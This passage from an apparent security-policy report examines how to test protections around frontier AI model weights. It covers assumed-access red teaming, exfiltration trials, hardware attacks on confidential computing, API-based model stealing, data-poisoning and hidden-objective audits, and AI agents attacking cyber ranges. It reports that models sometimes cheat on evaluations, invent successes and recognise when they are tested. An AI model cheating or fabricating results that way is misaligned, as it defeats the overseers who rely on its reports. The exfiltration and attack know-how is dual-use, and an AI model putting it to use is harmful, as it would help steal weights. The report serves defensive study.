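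Short deadlines can also be unrealistic. GAO describes a weapon programme that was supposed to install software patches within 21 days, even though fully testing a patch could take months. An AI developer could hardly replace every copy of a flawed chip in a data centre within two weeks, but it could disconnect the affected servers or restrict who uses them. A useful specification would state whether a temporary measure meets the deadline and when the permanent repair is due.

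After a repair, the team should test the system again with the same starting access. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether the repair worked or the second test was harder. The team should also try nearby routes. If it reaches the weights by a different path each time, another patch is unlikely to be enough. Gekker and colleagues want criteria for deciding when the developer should redesign the system instead, and they want successive tests to use different attack strategies.

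### Precedents in military and financial testing

Military exercises commonly have neutral referees, called the white cell, who can tell the attackers to continue as if they had passed a barrier that stopped them. The Pentagon's weapon testers also receive information and access they didn't gain themselves, to imitate moderate to advanced threats.

These testers distinguish three kinds of attacker. An insider has an account and physical access. A near-sider has physical access but no account, like a visitor touring a ship. A remote user has neither. GAO reports that one weapon system kept out remote users satisfactorily but not insiders or near-siders, so a test from outside alone would have made it look secure.

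Testers sometimes help the defenders as well. When operators failed to notice an attack on a weapon system, the testers told them about it to see how they would respond. Even if its alarms don't work, an AI developer could do the same to learn whether its staff can respond in time to stop the weights from being copied.

Leg-ups in European financial tests are a civilian version of the same practice. Under the European Commission's rules, the testers list possible leg-ups in their plan, and the regulator's test managers must approve any additions. Assumed access differs mainly in timing, since the team receives it at the start instead of after getting stuck.

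The financial rules also require a firm to select at least three attack scenarios, of which no more than one may be based on a forward-looking or fictional threat. This limit makes sense for banks, which have plenty of evidence about real attacks. A test against OC5 would probably need more hypothetical scenarios, because states hide the methods the test is meant to imitate.

### Whether granted access is a fair test

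Some officials responsible for the Pentagon's weapons told GAO that the tests were unfair because testers had more information and access than an adversary would have. They also said a test was unrealistic if the team relied on the programme's own staff to point out problem areas. Test organisations and the National Security Agency (NSA) rejected the complaint because real adversaries don't share the testers' limits on time and money. Most of the tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, while an adversary could spend months or years.

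The testers' reply is convincing for anything an attacker can reliably get with time and money, such as design documents or a login, but less so for access that would take exceptional luck. The case for assuming that an attacker has some foothold is strong, at least for military networks. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, wrote in its report for the 2022 financial year that years of assessments had borne out the assumption that adversaries had already breached the department's networks. An AI developer may be better protected than the Pentagon, but it would need evidence to show this.

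A test can still become unrealistic if the team receives everything at once. If testers with a login, a foothold on a server and a badge reach the weights, the developer doesn't know which of the three mattered. It is better to grant these one at a time and look for the smallest combination that works. If neither the login nor control of the server that handles approvals is enough alone, but the two together are, the developer can ask how likely a state is to obtain both and whether a single phishing email could give it both.

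The powers granted to testers should leave in place at least one barrier that the developer claims would hold. Otherwise, critics may also object that the test proves only the obvious. People are, however, poor at predicting which results will be obvious. Many of the officials GAO met, including some whose systems nobody had tested, believed their systems were secure and cited the controls they had installed.

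A harder problem is that whoever chooses the access testers are given can largely decide the result. A developer that knows its offices are weak but its remote logins are strong could give the testers a remote login and no badge. It could then truthfully say that its defences had held against a team with an insider's credentials. Outside approval of the access would help, as would requiring every summary of the result to state what access the testers started with. The European rules only partly achieve this. A firm's test report and summary must list the leg-ups given to the testers, but the regulator's attestation need not include either the leg-ups or the flags the team captured.

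Even an honest choice of which powers to grant testers relies on someone's opinion of what a state can do. Gekker and colleagues therefore want realistic intelligence about adversaries to inform the choice, and suggest government-led tests of frontier developers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo goes further and proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The teams would use real zero-days, physical intrusion and insider credentials, and developers would have to repair critical flaws quickly.

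### Scarce testers and sensitive findings

Most of the people who know how top-priority state operations work are in government, which is also short of them. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* (2019) reported a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams and nation-state attackers, and warned that unrepresentative tests could give commanders false confidence. Three years later, DOT&E said that shortages of people and resources still limited red-team tests. In 2023, the Pentagon's assessment programme combined intelligence specialists with the red teams that worked before and during exercises, and DOT&E said this made the imitation of adversaries more representative.

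Nevo's proposal would need many of the same people. If 20 specialists spent 12 weeks on each test, quarterly tests of five developers would take 4,800 person-weeks a year, or about 100 specialists working full time. Quarterly tests may be practical only if they are much smaller or if AI models do much of the work.

Assumed access reduces the shortage because the testers don't have to find a zero-day or recruit a spy. But it makes up for a lack of a state's assets more easily than a lack of its skill. A state's best operators, starting from the same employee's laptop as a commercial team, might move through the network more quietly, recognise an opening that the team would miss, or know how to disable a particular alarm. Giving the team a new starting point beyond each barrier ensures that it tests every barrier, but a more skilful attacker might still get past a barrier that stopped the team.

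The testers also learn which employees have the most useful accounts and which attack routes nearly worked, so their own company becomes a target for thieves. Gekker and colleagues suggest using assessors with security clearances, limiting who sees which findings, and setting strict rules for handling data. The financial rules require testers to delete stolen passwords securely. The regulator's test managers can ask for reports that leave out sensitive information.

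None of this erases what the testers remember, so a developer should count them among the people who could betray it. But much of what they know soon loses its value if the developer fixes the flaws they found. If the flaws go unfixed, the test may leave the developer worse off, because more people now know about them.

Government testers who use a real zero-day also risk losing a tool the government wants to use elsewhere, because the developer's logs may record the exploit. Granting a foothold avoids this risk and lets people without access to the government's secrets run the test. But only a real exploit shows whether the developer's monitoring would catch one. It might make sense to rely on granted footholds for most tests and use real exploits occasionally, against the machines where detection matters most.

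### The conclusion that remains

The probability that an operation succeeds by a particular route is the probability of obtaining the starting access multiplied by the probability of reaching the weights from there. A test with assumed access measures only the second probability. Since the first can't exceed 100 per cent, the second is an upper limit on the risk from one operation by that route. A developer can therefore estimate this limit without knowing how good a state is at stealing logins.

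If testers start from a granted login and fail to reach the weights in all ten attempts, the upper bound on the chance of success is still 26 per cent, and it applies only to attackers no more skilful than the testers. The bounds for different routes also add up. If tests showed that a login, a foothold and a tampered server each led to the weights at most 10 per cent of the time, an operation that tried all three could succeed up to 30 per cent of the time. Combining these routes or using ones that nobody tested could raise that figure further.

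A developer that passes the test in the example can say that ten testers failed to get a dummy copy of the weights out in six months, even with a particular employee's account and full knowledge of the design. To make a claim about SL4, the developer would also need evidence about the other accounts and routes, and some reason to think a state's operators would do little better than the testers did.

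## Proof-of-concept attacks and other results-based tests

The test of a compromised employee account ended with a check of whether the dummy file had reached a machine outside the company. This is a results-based test because it measures whether an attack achieves a stated outcome, rather than which controls the defender has.

Researchers can run results-based tests without a developer's help. They buy a chip or open an ordinary customer account, defeat one of its protections and publish a proof-of-concept attack, a working demonstration that a particular defence fails under stated conditions. Most red-team reports on frontier developers stay private, so these demonstrations are some of the best public evidence about the defences developers rely on.

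### The parts of a test

A results-based test needs a claim, a target, an attacker, a time limit and a scoring rule. The developer and the testers should write down all five before the attack begins. Otherwise, a developer that loses a late checkpoint can say it only meant to protect the finished model. Likewise, testers who steal only a list of passwords can claim that this is nearly as good as stealing the weights.

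The target has to let testers prove they succeeded without putting the real weights at risk, as the dummy file did in the account test. A decoy file of random numbers works well because nobody can guess or rebuild its contents, so anyone with a matching copy must have taken it from the protected storage.

Scoring is difficult because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND points out that a model can still work well with only four bits of each weight, and that even a quarter of some models might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of their total size. By that rule, testers who extract 200 gigabytes from a 2-terabyte decoy have succeeded.

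### Exfiltration trials

At SL4, RAND asks for both automated and manual exfiltration attempts. For the automated attempts, the developer installs software that keeps trying to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet from inside the protected environment. If it ever gets through, the environment is less isolated than the developer thought. For the manual attempts, a team starts on the server that holds the weights and looks for creative ways to get information out. The developer then closes the routes the team finds.

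The automated version is good at catching mistakes that appear between larger tests. An engineer might open a connection to fix a fault and forget to close it, and software that tests for openings every few minutes would find it the same day. But the software tries only the routes its developers thought of. Staff may also learn to ignore alarms that look like the test, which an intruder could then imitate.

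In the manual version, testers can find more unusual routes, such as hiding data in the error messages that a server sends to its manufacturer. Neither version, nor the account test, measures how hard it is to get the initial access.

A fuller trial might test the claim that someone who takes over one of the servers running the model for customers cannot remove a tenth of the weights. Six testers get control of one such server, along with the design documents, and have 30 days to move 200 gigabytes of the decoy to an outside machine that neutral referees control. The referees record four things:

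| Measure | What the referees record |
|---|---|
| Success | The largest share of the decoy that reached the outside machine |
| Time | Days until the first data left, and until 200 gigabytes had left |
| Cost | Person-days of work and money spent, with the access granted at the start listed separately |
| Time to detection | Hours from the testers' first action, and from the first data leaving, until staff recognised an attack |

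Together, these measures are more useful than a simple pass or fail. If the testers find a route that carries 5 megabytes a second, they need about 11 hours to move 200 gigabytes. The claim holds if staff cut the connection after four hours, when the testers have 72 gigabytes, or 3.6 per cent of the file, but fails if staff take 14 hours. A developer that cuts its response time from ten hours to two has improved its defences, even though it would have passed both times.

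The time limit also affects how stealthy the testers can be. To move 200 gigabytes in 30 days, they must average about 77 kilobytes a second, while a state with a year to spare needs only about 6. A slower leak may be much harder to notice. The referees could therefore also count the attack as a success if the testers keep a route open undetected that could carry 200 gigabytes within a year. Hard limits on how much data can leave would change this calculation, and developers can analyse those limits separately.

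### Three attacks on confidential computing

Some defences come from suppliers, so outsiders can test them on their own equipment. Confidential computing is the most important example for model weights. Computers normally hold data unencrypted in memory while they work on it, so whoever controls the operating system can read it. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts that memory with keys the operating system never has.

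The chip also produces an attestation, a signed statement of what software it is running and whether its protections are on. A developer can check this before sending the machine the key that decrypts the weights. Nvidia's version, described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), also protects the AI chips and the links between them. The customer checks one attestation from the main processor and another from the AI chip.

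RAND included confidential computing in its SL4 benchmark because the experts it consulted overwhelmingly agreed on its importance. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth among all AI security priorities.

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on it. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a computer's memory and the rest of the machine.

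| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Mostly the WireTap team |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer generation |
| What they broke | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers | Intel's attestation for its SGX technology | Intel's attestation for SGX and the newer TDX, and protected data on AMD servers |
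| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | The server's motherboard | The server and its memory | The server, its memory and the core of its operating system |

The attacks exploit a shared weakness in the processors, which always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). Someone watching the encrypted traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and sometimes work out what they are. Intel's earlier technology for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server version can protect a terabyte, which is much closer to what a frontier model needs.

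The attacks are also quick. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the WireTap team extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. Neither figure includes the time an attacker would need to get to the server.

TEE.fail matters most for AI because it also affected Nvidia's system. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that they extracted a key from an Intel machine with fully up-to-date protections and used it to sign false attestations. This let them present a genuine attestation from an Nvidia chip in another computer as if the chip were in their own. Language model software that they ran on an unprotected machine still passed Nvidia's check.

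The researchers forged the attestation, which is the evidence that connects the Nvidia chip to a trustworthy machine, without breaking the encryption inside the chip. If a developer releases its decryption key to any machine with an attestation that passes its checks, a thief with a forged one could receive the key and read the weights. Nobody has publicly shown this against a frontier model, and it would be harder to fool a developer that also checks the identity of each machine.

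The fact that this attack went around Nvidia's own protections does not show that they are sound. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of how they work, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, which may be part of the reason outsiders have found fewer flaws in it.

The low cost of equipment also means that RAND's estimate of insiders' chances is probably too low for this generation of chips. Its experts thought that attackers below the level of a state had little chance of penetrating physical hardware security. But even the weakest class of attacker can afford $1,000, and the class above ordinary professionals includes insiders. A data-centre technician with some electronics skill already has time alone with the server, which is the hardest thing to get.

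### Outside the threat model

Intel and AMD accept that the attacks work but don't regard them as failures of their products. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

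This is a fair description of what the companies had promised. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, explains that customers must trust whoever houses the machine not to attack the hardware. In most clouds, the same company houses the machine and runs its software, so the customer trusts that company with the hardware but not with the software. This arrangement makes sense against a remote hacker or a cloud employee who can log in but never enters the building.

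It makes much less sense against a state, which can recruit a technician or tamper with a server before delivery. RAND anticipated the problem. Its SL4 benchmark requires confidential computing that includes protection against physical attacks, and RAND noted in 2024 that the versions for AI chips lacked that protection. A developer that turns on today's confidential computing therefore hasn't met the SL4 requirement, though it still gains real protection against remote intruders, and none of the three attacks shows otherwise.

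A quick repair is unlikely. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't use an update to change how its current processors encrypt memory. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, and instead proposes that the organisation managing a machine issue a certificate for its processor. Before sending any secrets, a customer would check that the processor in the attestation is one the organisation has certified. The check adds only about five milliseconds, and it would stop an attacker from passing off a machine in a garage as one in a guarded data centre.

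But Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, including through a compromised supply chain. Even with the certificate, stopping these attackers therefore depends on guards, cameras and inspections. KU Leuven says an attacker might reach the motherboard through data-centre maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance, and that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

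### What researchers added in 2026

Attacks that once required physical access may also become possible remotely. Some of the team behind Battering RAM had published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024. Intel and AMD addressed it with software fixes, but Battering RAM showed that the underlying weakness remained. In August 2026, researchers presented an attack on Windows 11 that makes a computer treat its memory as larger than it is, so that two addresses lead to the same data. Earlier attacks of this kind required someone to open the machine. According to Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver*, on several consumer memory modules this one needs only a script.

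AI data centres don't use consumer modules, so the result doesn't show that a remote attacker could read protected weights. It does show that an attack that requires physical access today may not require it later. InfoQ (2026) describes another attack, on AMD memory controllers, that can read and write memory the processor is supposed to block access to.

The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, a 2026 attack that starts with an ordinary program on an Nvidia graphics chip and ends with control of the whole computer. It took less than 20 seconds on the researchers' test machine. The attack worked even with the standard hardware defence against such break-ins switched on, because it used a previously unknown flaw in Nvidia's driver software.

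The test machine used an RTX A6000, a workstation card, rather than a chip that developers use to train frontier models. The attacker also has to run a program on the same chip as the victim. That makes the attack a greater concern for cloud customers who share hardware than for a developer whose weights sit on dedicated servers, which RAND requires from SL3 upward. But a developer's researchers also download a lot of outside code, and one of them could unknowingly run the attacker's program.

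### Copying part of a model through its public interface

Confidential computing doesn't protect a model from the people who are allowed to use it. In March 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that ordinary customers could recover some of a model's weights by querying it. For less than $20, the researchers copied the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. This layer turns a model's internal calculations into a score for each possible next word or word fragment.

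The researchers also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a number describing its architecture that OpenAI had kept secret. OpenAI confirmed that they were right. They estimated that copying the model's final layer would cost less than $2,000 but chose not to do it.

The attack relied on interfaces that gave customers detailed numbers about the model's choices along with its text. The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. OpenAI, for example, stopped customers from combining two features in the way the attack required, which also blocked some legitimate uses of that combination.

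The final layer is a small part of a large model. GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI has published, has 12,288 numbers in its final layer for each of 50,257 possible tokens. That is about 618 million numbers, or roughly 0.35 per cent of the model's 175 billion. The researchers had no method for reaching the other layers, and an attacker can't run the model with only the final one.

This result shows that customers of a commercial model could learn some of its weights, which many people at the time would have thought impossible. It doesn't contradict RAND's experts, who gave full model extraction little chance of success below the level of a state. Anyone judging a developer's interface can usefully repeat the attack after each change to it, since a new feature could bring the problem back.

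### Tests of integrity

Tests of detecting tampering with a model reverse the usual arrangement. The testers secretly change the training data or the model, and the defenders have to find the change. The scoring rule has to count false alarms, because otherwise a defender could score perfectly by calling every model compromised.

False alarms matter more than a test with equal numbers of altered and clean models suggests. Suppose defenders examine 10 altered models and 10 clean ones, catch eight of the altered ones and wrongly flag one clean one. If only 10 of a developer's 1,000 checkpoints had been altered, the same method would raise about 107 alarms, and only eight would be real. Investigators would need a quick way to sort real alarms from false ones, or they would soon stop investigating them.

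In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known public exercise of this type, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and then asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

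This supports Banerjee and Aarne's view that talking to a model is unlikely to reveal a backdoor and that investigators need to look inside it. It is less reassuring about detecting a real attack, because the teams knew they were looking for something, while a developer usually has no particular reason to suspect a given model. A state would also design its change to the model to survive an investigation.

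Developers can test their data filters in a similar way. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how good a filter would have to be. They start from Anthropic's experiment, in which 250 malicious documents, or about 287,000 tokens, were enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9 per cent of such material, an attacker has to plant 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is still only 0.00029 per cent of the training data for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If the filter catches 99 per cent, the attacker has to plant 29 million tokens.

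A developer could plant 10,000 harmless marked documents and count how many get through. About ten would get through the better filter and 100 through the worse one, so the developer could easily tell the filters apart with a test of this size. But the score would apply only to poison that resembles the planted documents. Banerjee and Aarne cite a technique for producing poisoned data that gets past defences even when the defenders know exactly what the attack is trying to achieve.

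One proposal is to split a full integrity exercise in two, because few people are expert in both espionage and machine learning. Teams from US intelligence agencies would try to break into the systems that hold training data, and specialist companies would start with that access and try to corrupt a model. The specialists would have full access and plenty of time in the first round, then less of both in each later round. The first round in which the defenders detect and block them would indicate how much protection the rest of the system has to provide.

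The specialists would work on a replica, since an attack on a real training run could ruin it and waste millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure a replica is realistic enough. They are also unsure how to test poisoning in the early stages of training, because later training might remove the planted behaviour. But in a 2024 experiment that popularised the term "sleeper agents", hidden behaviour persisted through the standard methods for making models safe.

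*Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* (Miyazono, 2025) proposes that the US government pay for exercises like these through a $250 million pilot. A new office under the Defense and Commerce departments would hire red teams to poison training data and try to access frontier developers' model weights. Blue teams would try to detect the poison and advise the developers on security. The budget includes $10 million for each of two contractors on each of seven tasks, plus $45 million for secure computing clusters and prototype data centres built to SL4. Red teams would start after 60 days and demonstrate poisoning on released models by day 180.

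The plan is specific about money and dates but much less specific about what would count as success. Miyazono would judge the pilot by the quality of its studies, how well the poisoning worked and the value of a scheduled exercise. A stricter version would set in advance the number of poisoned documents, the share that defenders must find and the number of false alarms they may raise. Miyazono also wants the poison to be "benign but detectable", which is sensible for safety but could make the defenders look better than they are. Six months is also short for an attack that has to survive a whole training run.

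Integrity tests should also cover the software that runs a model. GPUBreach changed a single instruction in a widely used Nvidia library, and the accuracy of major image-recognition models fell from as much as 80 per cent to roughly zero. The models' weights hadn't changed, so an investigator who checked only the weights would find nothing wrong, and responses took about as long as before. Anyone who measured the models' accuracy would notice the sabotage, so the university's description of it as all but undetectable seems too strong.

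### Bounties and exploit prices

Reports of results-based tests often include the cost of the attack, and attacks also have market prices. Companies pay bounties to people who report flaws, and brokers buy exploits (working tools for using a flaw) and resell them, often to governments. A system whose exploits cost $2 million is presumably harder to break than one whose exploits cost $20,000.

RAND reported in 2024 that single zero-days sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the product. Later offers have gone higher. In August 2025, a new broker in the United Arab Emirates advertised up to $20 million for tools that could break into any smartphone with a text message. In October, Apple raised its top bounty to $2 million, with bonuses that could raise a payment above $5 million. The sums are smaller for AI companies. OpenAI raised its maximum bounty from $20,000 to $100,000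 in March 2025. Apple has offered up to $1 million for the most serious attacks on Private Cloud Compute, the protected servers that run its AI models.

A bounty offer is weaker evidence of what a flaw costs to find than a sale is. If someone claims a $100,000 bounty, the flaw probably cost that person less than $100,000 to find. If nobody claims it, the flaw may be very expensive to find, or the people who could find it may be working on something else or have sold it to a broker for more. A state that already knows about the flaw has no reason to report it for any bounty a company is likely to offer.

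Cost estimates can also be badly wrong until someone tries the attack. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of equipment for watching memory traffic at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

RAND's more basic objection to measuring security by the cost of an attack is that states reuse tools they have already paid for. A $2.5 million exploit used against 100 targets costs $25,000 per target. RAND cites an earlier study in which the median zero-day lasted five years before an outsider found it, which leaves plenty of time for reuse. Some states also pay very little to find new flaws. Chinese law, for example, requires people to report them to the government, which can learn of them before the product's maker has released a fix.

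One reply is that each use of an exploit puts its value at risk, because the target may notice it and tell the manufacturer, who then fixes the flaw for everyone. If a use has a 2 per cent chance of exposing a $2.5 million exploit, it costs the state $50,000 on average. If the developer's monitoring raises that chance to 40 per cent, the average cost is $1 million. RAND itself acknowledges this risk. Prices are therefore relevant to states, but only in combination with the chance of detection, which no market reports.

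Even $1 million is only a tenth of the budget RAND assumes for a standard state operation and a thousandth of the budget for a top-priority one. An intelligence service that badly wanted a frontier model would probably pay it. Prices are more useful for judging what criminals can afford and whether a product is getting harder to attack over time.

### From one broken defence to a stolen model

TEE.fail shows that an attacker with physical access and control of the operating system can forge attestations on particular Intel processors with $1,000 worth of equipment. Because other researchers can check this result by repeating the attack, it is much stronger evidence than an expert's score, and a data centre cannot refute it with documentation.

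To steal a model this way, a state would still have to get someone to the right server, fit the board without setting off an alarm, take over the operating system, obtain the key to the weights and move terabytes of data out of the building. The researchers worked on their own machines, where no guard was watching and a failed attempt only lost them time. Their success doesn't show that the other steps would work, or that a developer's staff would fail to notice.

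A proof-of-concept attack should change a risk estimate more if the estimate relied heavily on the defence that the attack breaks. Suppose a theft requires five independent steps, and a state has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at each of the first four. If people had also given the fifth step a 70 per cent chance, proving that it always works would raise the estimated chance of a successful theft from 17 to 24 per cent. If they had given it a 2 per cent chance, the estimate would rise from about 0.5 to 24 per cent. A developer that relied on confidential computing to stop dishonest technicians is closer to the second case.

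That developer could test the remaining steps on its own premises. With the referees' approval, a technician could fit a harmless board of the same size to one server during routine maintenance, and the referees could time how long it takes anyone to find it. If no one has found the board after three months, a technician working for a state could probably have planted one undetected.

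## AI models as the attackers

A person must do physical tasks such as fitting a circuit board, but most of an attack happens at a keyboard, and AI models can now do much of that work. A developer can therefore use them to test its own defences. Such a test can look identical to a capability test, which measures how dangerous a model is, but its purpose is to learn about the network. It therefore helps to use a model whose skill the evaluators already know something about.

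Engineers turn a model into a tester by connecting it to software that runs the commands it writes and returns the output. They call the combination an agent. An agent might list the files it can read, find a password in one of them, try that password on another machine, and continue until it reaches its goal or uses up its budget, which is usually set in tokens.

### A test of a real research platform

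In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had several models attack a staging copy of the cloud platform where its researchers work. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise. The copy was separate from the real platform and held no real data, but the flaws the models found applied equally to both.

The imagined attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access, which was a command line on one virtual machine. It aimed to gain permissions it shouldn't have, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. This is a form of assumed access, and a frontier developer could run the same test.

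AISI used the models in three ways:

| Set-up | What the model worked on | What people did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-code review | The platform's private code | Started the review and sorted the reports | The most "high" and "critical" reports, many of them exaggerated |
| Autonomous attack | The staging copy, with a researcher's access | Built the test and checked the findings | A route to other users' data |
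| Guided attack | The staging copy | Approved every action and followed the best leads by hand | The same underlying flaw |

The flaw was in how the platform kept its users apart. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other users' work and data, without those users doing anything. One model found the route for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000, not counting staff time. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

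This is strong evidence against any claim that the platform kept its researchers' data separate. It doesn't measure how reliably models find such flaws, because AISI doesn't report how many attempts failed. But every model AISI used found something worth fixing, including weaknesses in access controls and the software supply chain.

The exercise also tested AISI's alarms, which matched those on the real platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, so a developer with only that system could have suffered the same attack without knowing. A more advanced system detected some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to assume credentials.

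### Checking what a model reports

The models often misjudged the severity of their own findings. When an experienced engineer checked the reports from the source-code review, many of the problems were less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit. Some were compromises that AISI had made deliberately. In other cases, code that the model hadn't examined already dealt with the problem. The review was the easiest set-up to start, but it took the most staff time overall.

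AISI passed some reports through a second model before its engineers saw them. As a made-up example, suppose a review produces 200 reports, only 10 of which describe real flaws, and an engineer needs 45 minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 150 hours. If a second model discards 80 per cent of the false reports and two of the real ones, the remaining 46 take about 35 hours, but two real flaws stay in the system. Whether using the second model is worthwhile depends on how serious those two flaws are, which nobody knows at the time.

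An agent that attacks a running system can provide better evidence than a code review. If the agent returns the contents of a file that a researcher shouldn't be able to read, that proves the attack route works. An engineer still has to judge how much the file matters.

The referees should check such a result independently, because models sometimes cheat. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models increasingly cheat in evaluations and learn to recognise when they are being evaluated. An agent might invent a success, or reach the target through a fault in the test software that no intruder could use. Putting fresh random data in the decoy file before each run would expose an invented success, but someone would have to read the agent's log to detect that it had exploited such a fault.

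### Zero Energy

A real platform changes from week to week, which makes it hard to compare attackers or repeat a test exactly. A cyber range, a simulated network built for attack exercises, avoids this problem but is less realistic. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a case study by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautions that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of the real world.

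AISI spent five months building and securing its hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and the NCSC reviewed its design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find, so a model had to discover a flaw that the designers had missed.

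AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
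| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row put the 95 per cent lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate at about 78 per cent (0.05^(1/12)). That bound applies only to this network under these conditions, and another company's network might be much harder or easier. AISI also saw new behaviour from both Astra models on its ranges, where they formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools instead of only trying known techniques.

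Among other conditions that helped the models, AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit their help with hacking. This makes the result a poor guide to what a member of the public could do, but removing the safeguards is the right choice for imitating a state, which might have its own model or a stolen copy without them.

The network had automatic security controls but no staff watching it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the test therefore can't show whether the models would have avoided detection on a live network. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of more than 15 hours, which could be enough time for an alert security team to cut it off.

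A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started with an intruder's foothold in the network. The result is therefore better evidence of their ability to move through a network than of their ability to break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

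Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't download tools or look up recent flaws. The range was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer openings but also less to search.

Even with these conditions, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run matters for RAND's classes of operation because it would fit within the time and budget of an amateur (OC1). Few amateurs could break into a hardened network by hand, even with a foothold. Anyone who claims that a system resists amateurs or ordinary professionals should therefore state which AI models they assume those attackers have.

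### Defenders who respond

Models seem to have improved less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that the model averaged 100 per cent on tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks it scored 52 per cent, up from 51 per cent. These scores depend on the tasks Irregular chose, so they don't mean that GPT-6 Astra would escape notice in half of real attacks. But they suggest that the absence of defenders mattered in the Zero Energy test.

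Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations tested different targets. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, and Irregular's targets may have been stronger or lacked a foothold like the one AISI provided by mistake.

A better range would include defenders who can lock accounts and disconnect machines. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes ranges in which some AI agents defend the network while others attack it. In its tests without active defenders, the attacking agents succeeded in 41 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the scenario. Running the same scenarios with and without defenders measures how much difference the defence makes. The most relevant range for a developer would use the developer's own security staff and alarms, since an AI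 defender might respond within seconds to a warning that a tired employee would leave until morning.

### Cheaper attempts

Human red teams rarely attack the same system often enough to estimate a success rate. Showing that the rate is below 2 per cent takes 149 failures in a row, which would require about 100 person-years if three people spent 12 weeks on each attempt. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 149 runs would come to about $25,000, though failed runs would probably cost more because an agent that finds nothing tends to use its whole budget.

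However, a large number of runs can give false confidence, because one model may miss the same vulnerability every time. Using several models would help, since AISI found that they had different strengths, but models trained on similar material may still miss some of the same vulnerabilities.

Measuring how many planted weaknesses a tester misses is harder when the tester is an AI model. The model may recognise published flaws from its training data, so a demanding test needs unpublished ones. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that building such a test responsibly would mean buying information about zero-days for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Planting ordinary configuration mistakes is much cheaper and would still test whether the model finds the kind of flaw that AISI's platform contained.

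AI testers also make it practical to test continuously. Suppose an engineer accidentally opens a route to the weights on a random day. If tests always caught such mistakes, the route would stay open for an average of six months with yearly testing, or three and a half days with weekly testing. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its strongest models continually test the containment around its frontier training.

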